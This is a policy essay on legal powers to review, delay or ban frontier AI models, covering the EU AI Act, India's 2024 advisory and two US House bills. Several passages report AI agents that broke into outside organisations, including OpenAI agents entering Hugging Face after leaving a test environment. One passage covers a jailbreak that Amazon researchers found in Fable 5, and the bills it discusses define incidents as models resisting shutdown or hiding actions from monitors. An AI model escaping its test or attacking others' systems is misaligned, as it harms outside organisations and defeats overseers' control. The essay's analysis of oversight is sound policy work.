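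The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Below a turnover of €500 million the maximum is €15 million, which is three-quarters of annual turnover for a start-up with €20 million. Fines must be proportionate, so the start-up is unlikely to pay that much, but its investors may still worry about it.

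Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models before release. A developer doesn't have to wait for an evaluation to finish unless the Commission orders it to. Officials sought information about Mythos before it launched, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model*, which relied on a Courthouse News report. The headline probably overstates the step, because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for such models.

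The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission did not name the recipients. Officials asked how companies protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). The question about evaluators could help security researchers if it leads companies to give more researchers access to their models.

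In October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach. A likely reason is that the Act excludes testing before release. A developer could argue that its model was still being tested when it broke in, and officials could reply that attacking an outside organisation's server is no longer a test. It would be odd if the Act covered a model's effects on customers but not on people it attacked before release.

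By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It had not publicly taken any further action. The open letter's signatories want it to proceed to evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

The amendment that came into force on July 27 also gave the AI Office stronger powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists on-site inspections, binding commitments, fines and periodic penalties. The periodic penalties can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. The powers over the models themselves come from the original Act.

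The amendment also limits how the AI Office can use the new powers. Before the office finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it might order. It must publish the final decision, and the company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic got far less warning and explanation in June. The European procedure would be too slow for a real emergency, but it gives a company specific findings to dispute.

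### India's two weeks of asking for permission

On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible, warn users through a consent pop-up and mark generated content so that others could trace it, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024).

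The advisory came shortly before national elections, after Google's Gemini chatbot gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The ministry worried about what chatbots might tell voters, a concern closer to China's than to those behind the American review. The advisory didn't define "under-tested", set a test or give officials a deadline. Because every generative model makes mistakes, a cautious company could have concluded that every model needed permission.

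Start-up founders objected to the advisory at once. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. Its scope was also unclear. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) describes it as covering all intermediaries and platforms, while Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* says it was addressed to the largest social media companies.

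The ministry replaced the advisory on March 15. Platforms could offer an under-tested model without permission if they labelled its answers as possibly unreliable. They no longer had to report to the ministry on the actions they had taken, but most of the other duties remained, in milder language, according to MyIndMakers' *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products*.

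Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. The reversal was quick, but the ministry had also issued the rule without working out how anyone would get permission. Two weeks is too short to show how the rule would have affected Indian developers or users. Because the advisory was public, founders and lawyers could read it and say what was wrong with it, which outsiders could not do with the unpublished American framework.

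## Proposals for an approval process set in law

Congress has never passed a law on when the government may delay or withdraw an AI model. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore relied on export law, and the review framework relies on companies' cooperation. Two House bills from July 2026 would let the government stop an AI model in an emergency, but neither would require developers to get permission before a release.

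### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers would have to publish a report on each model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the day of its release.

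Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit and register with the Commerce Department. As with a licence, a company could not operate a frontier model without registering. But the form covers details such as owners and addresses, and the bill doesn't let officials refuse a company because its model is dangerous. The largest developers would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the department, to report on the developers' safeguards at least every six months.

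Under section 8, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

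If the bill had been in force in June and had covered Fable 5, the secretary could have issued a provisional order on June 12, after giving Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have had 30 days to hold it and rule. The provisional order would have lapsed after 45 days, on July 27, or a week after the ruling if that came sooner. To keep the model offline, the secretary would have had to issue a final order with written findings before then. The final order would have lapsed after 90 days, on October 25 at the latest, unless the secretary made new findings.

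At the hearing, the secretary would have to show Anthropic the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate. The company had no such right in June. However, the secretary could choose a hearing officer to run the hearing, and a court could not review the evidence until there was a final order. The actual order lasted 18 days, so even under this bill it would probably have ended before a judge considered whether Amazon's finding justified it.

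The secretary would also have had trouble meeting the standard. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find a few simple flaws that other models could find too. On the public evidence, that falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used another law for that purpose. But officials could give a different reason, such as the risk from foreign military intelligence cited in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. A court would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of their reason. If officials claimed only a smaller danger, section 8 would not apply, and they could keep using export law.

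The compute threshold leaves another gap, because Section 8 would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous. According to the December disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are among them. The department could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so increasingly capable models would fall outside the law as training became more efficient.

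### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering AI through a hosted service or API, if the computing used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at market prices. These companies would have to be able to cut off a user, stop a model from answering and shut the model down completely.

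The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". These include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage also counts. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the bill calls for officials to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

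A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, apparently without waiting for the secretary's answer. It would reach a judge much faster than under the FRONTIER Act. But the order would have no expiry date, so a company that lost in court might never get its model back.

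The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) argued in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic and that the bill addresses this problem. The bill's text doesn't support the second claim well. It excludes behaviour during structured testing, and Amazon's finding came from a test and caused no damage, so Homeland Security could not have used that finding to issue the June order under the bill.

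The sponsors' other example, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, fits better. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, so the example raises the same question as in the EU about models that escape from a test.

| | June 2026 export order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
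| Main ground | Access by foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Warning | 90 minutes | Notice and a chance to fix, unless too urgent | None required |
| Duration | Until the department withdrew it | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit |
| Court review of the evidence | Very limited | After a final order | Within 60 days of the order |
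| Open weights | Published weights fall outside export rules | Covered, with a new report when weights come out | Hosted services only |

### Where the bills stand

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) had become law by early December. In September, the FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Both acts will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

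The FRONTIER Act began as one part of a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released for comment in June. The sponsors turned that part into a bill in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The full draft ranged from workforce training and AI literacy to cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Congressional Research Service noted that it would also provide for security testing of frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

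Newer proposals are at an even earlier stage. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for an AI safety law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The MONITOR Act, the new Senate bill that would require government approval before release, is the closest to a licensing law.

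### Who wants a power to block models

Anthropic supports a transparent legal process through which the government could block unsafe releases. This goes further than its position in 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The company has an obvious interest in clear rules after what happened in June, and it can afford to comply more easily than a start-up can. But a blocking power would also bind Anthropic, which is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously.

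The Center for American Progress wants the executive branch to have a narrower power to restrict a model temporarily. It also wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply no matter which law officials use. That would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act, whose protections depend on why officials act. The Center calls both House bills early attempts to address these problems.

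Congress would find it hard to override a ban on a model. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. The president would have to sign the cancellation, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override a veto. A president who had approved the ban would rarely sign. Congress could instead write the law so that every ban ends after a set period, such as 60 days, unless lawmakers vote to extend it. That would give them real control, but a slow or divided Congress might let a dangerous model return.

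Opponents of prior approval, such as the James Madison Institute, would keep testing voluntary. Others would rely on disclosure, audits or lawsuits. These measures avoid delaying useful models and make it harder for officials to favour one company over another. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent the largest disasters, because a developer worth $10 billion cannot pay for $50 billion in damage.

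Audits don't have this problem, but their reliability depends on the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would protect its licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, unless someone was killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff could show wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it would leave losing the licence as the main penalty for a careless verifier.

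### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 is the main working alternative to approval. It requires frontier developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Neither law lets officials delay a model's release.

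*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how to put SB 53 into practice. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check what companies claim. Ziosi presents this as a response to the dilemma that legislating too early may lock in poor rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Disclosure produces evidence that can improve later laws.

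The study also shows that a disclosure law leaves much undecided when it passes. California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and a plan for AI that can fully automate AI research. Some contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives the incident reports. They know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

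SB 53 would have done little about the problem that alarmed Washington in April. A company can publish its report on launch day, which gives defenders no head start, and the state cannot stop a release even if the report is worrying. Disclosure laws are better at showing over several years whether companies keep their promises than at dealing with a dangerous model that is about to be released.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing their own rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bar would take effect as soon as the law passed, while the federal duty to publish a safety framework would begin a year later. For up to a year, developers might not have to publish a framework under either state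 or federal law. Congress could fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

### Release when a deadline passes

Under an approval law, officials could block a model by never finishing their review. The law can prevent this by setting a deadline for the review and letting the developer release the model if the government misses it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, but would not let CAISI block a release. The developer could also go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. The institute points out that such a rule is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If an agency had two teams that each needed 30 days to test a model, and four developers submitted models in the same week, two of the models would reach a 30-day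 deadline before testing began.

Developers could also exploit the deadline by submitting models when the agency is busy or by answering questions slowly. The review period should therefore start only when the submission is complete, and pause while the agency waits for the developer. Even with those rules, the agency would need enough staff for busy months, and some of those staff would have little to do in quiet months.

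For closed models this seems a fair price. If an untested model proves dangerous, officials with an emergency power can still have it withdrawn.

### Published criteria

Developers need to know which models the government will review and what would make it refuse approval. Courts also need a standard for judging the decision.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted, which Lutnick's first letter apparently did not do. But the secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department had already published assessment methods, so a secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any. The bill should require the department to publish these methods before it can issue a final order.

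The verifiers' standard is also vague. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Careful experts could easily disagree about how to compare faster medical research with a small chance of a major cyberattack.

Clear criteria take time to write. The institute notes that the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them. Published criteria also go out of date, and developers can design models to fall just below them, though keeping the test questions secret would make this harder.

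### Time to fix a flaw

A legal right to repair a model before it is banned would protect customers from losing a product over a flaw the developer could fix, and would give the developer a reason to cooperate. Anthropic, for example, had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5, and needed less than three weeks to produce a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique.

The FRONTIER Act offers developers "an opportunity to cure" but sets no minimum length, so officials might argue that 90 minutes was enough. A fixed period, perhaps three days for a narrow jailbreak, would be harder to evade. However, attackers could use the flaw during those days, and a developer in a hurry may install a crude filter that also blocks legitimate requests. Officials could reduce the first risk by requiring the developer to switch off the affected ability while it works on a repair. They would still need to act immediately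 if a model was already causing serious harm.

### Access for defenders during a ban

Banning everyone from using a model also blocks the people trying to fix the flaws it can exploit. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary limit an order to particular people, uses or ways of accessing the model. An order could leave Mythos 5 available to verified security teams, including foreign ones, while blocking the public. But the bill doesn't require officials to consider a narrower order. In June, officials restored listed organisations' access to Mythos 5 only after two weeks.

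A better law would let verified defenders keep their access to the model unless officials explained in writing why that access was also dangerous. The developer would need to verify them in advance, because nobody can check thousands of identities during an emergency. Attackers would have reason to steal these accounts. The law would also need to give independent researchers, as well as large organisations, a way to get verified.

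This protection makes sense when the danger comes from people misusing a model. If the model itself has been breaking into other companies' systems, it may be just as dangerous when defenders use it, and a complete shutdown would be reasonable.

### Protection for people who report flaws

Legal protection usually covers the person who reports a problem. SB 53, for example, protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks at their own company. It would not have helped Amazon's researchers, who worked for another company and did not fear punishment. Security experts worry more that an honest report will get a useful model banned.

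The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for anyone to report a critical safety incident. The department would have to read reports from developers but would not be required to read those from the public. The bill's list of incidents also omits jailbreaks, so one that a researcher found without causing harm might not count as a reportable incident.

Congress could add jailbreaks to the list and require officials to reproduce a reported flaw before using it to justify a ban. Together with time for repairs, these changes would make reporting less risky for everyone who relies on the model. The reproduction requirement would also guard against misleading reports from competitors, several of whom contacted officials about Anthropic before the June order. Its main drawback is delay, since reproducing a complicated attack could take days. Researchers would also need protection from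 lawsuits, with limits that exclude acts such as breaking into a real hospital's computer systems.

### A separate test for open weights

Because nobody can recall published weights, a law that treats open and closed models the same will be too strict for closed models or too lax for open ones. The FRONTIER Act makes a useful start by counting the publication of weights as a major change to a model if their release calls for a new risk assessment. In that case, a company that first offered a model through its own servers would have to publish a second report by the day it released the weights.

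This is still only a disclosure requirement. The bill's emergency orders would extend to modified copies of a model, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using them. The AI Kill Switch Act would be narrower, because it would not cover a company that only published weights, though it might cover a large cloud company that hosted the model. Its exemption for academic and non-commercial use would protect most university projects.

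A stronger law would require an outside group to test what a skilled team could do with the model after retraining it, and would require explicit approval before publication if the results were bad enough. Automatic release after a missed deadline is riskier for open-weight models because no later order can retrieve the weights. But an open-ended delay would invite a First Amendment challenge, so the law could require officials who need more time to ask a judge for a short extension.

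Such a test could cost more than a small developer can afford, so the government should pay for it or limit it to models stronger than the best open-weight ones already available. That limit would exempt most American open-weight models for now, because the strongest open-weight models available are Chinese.
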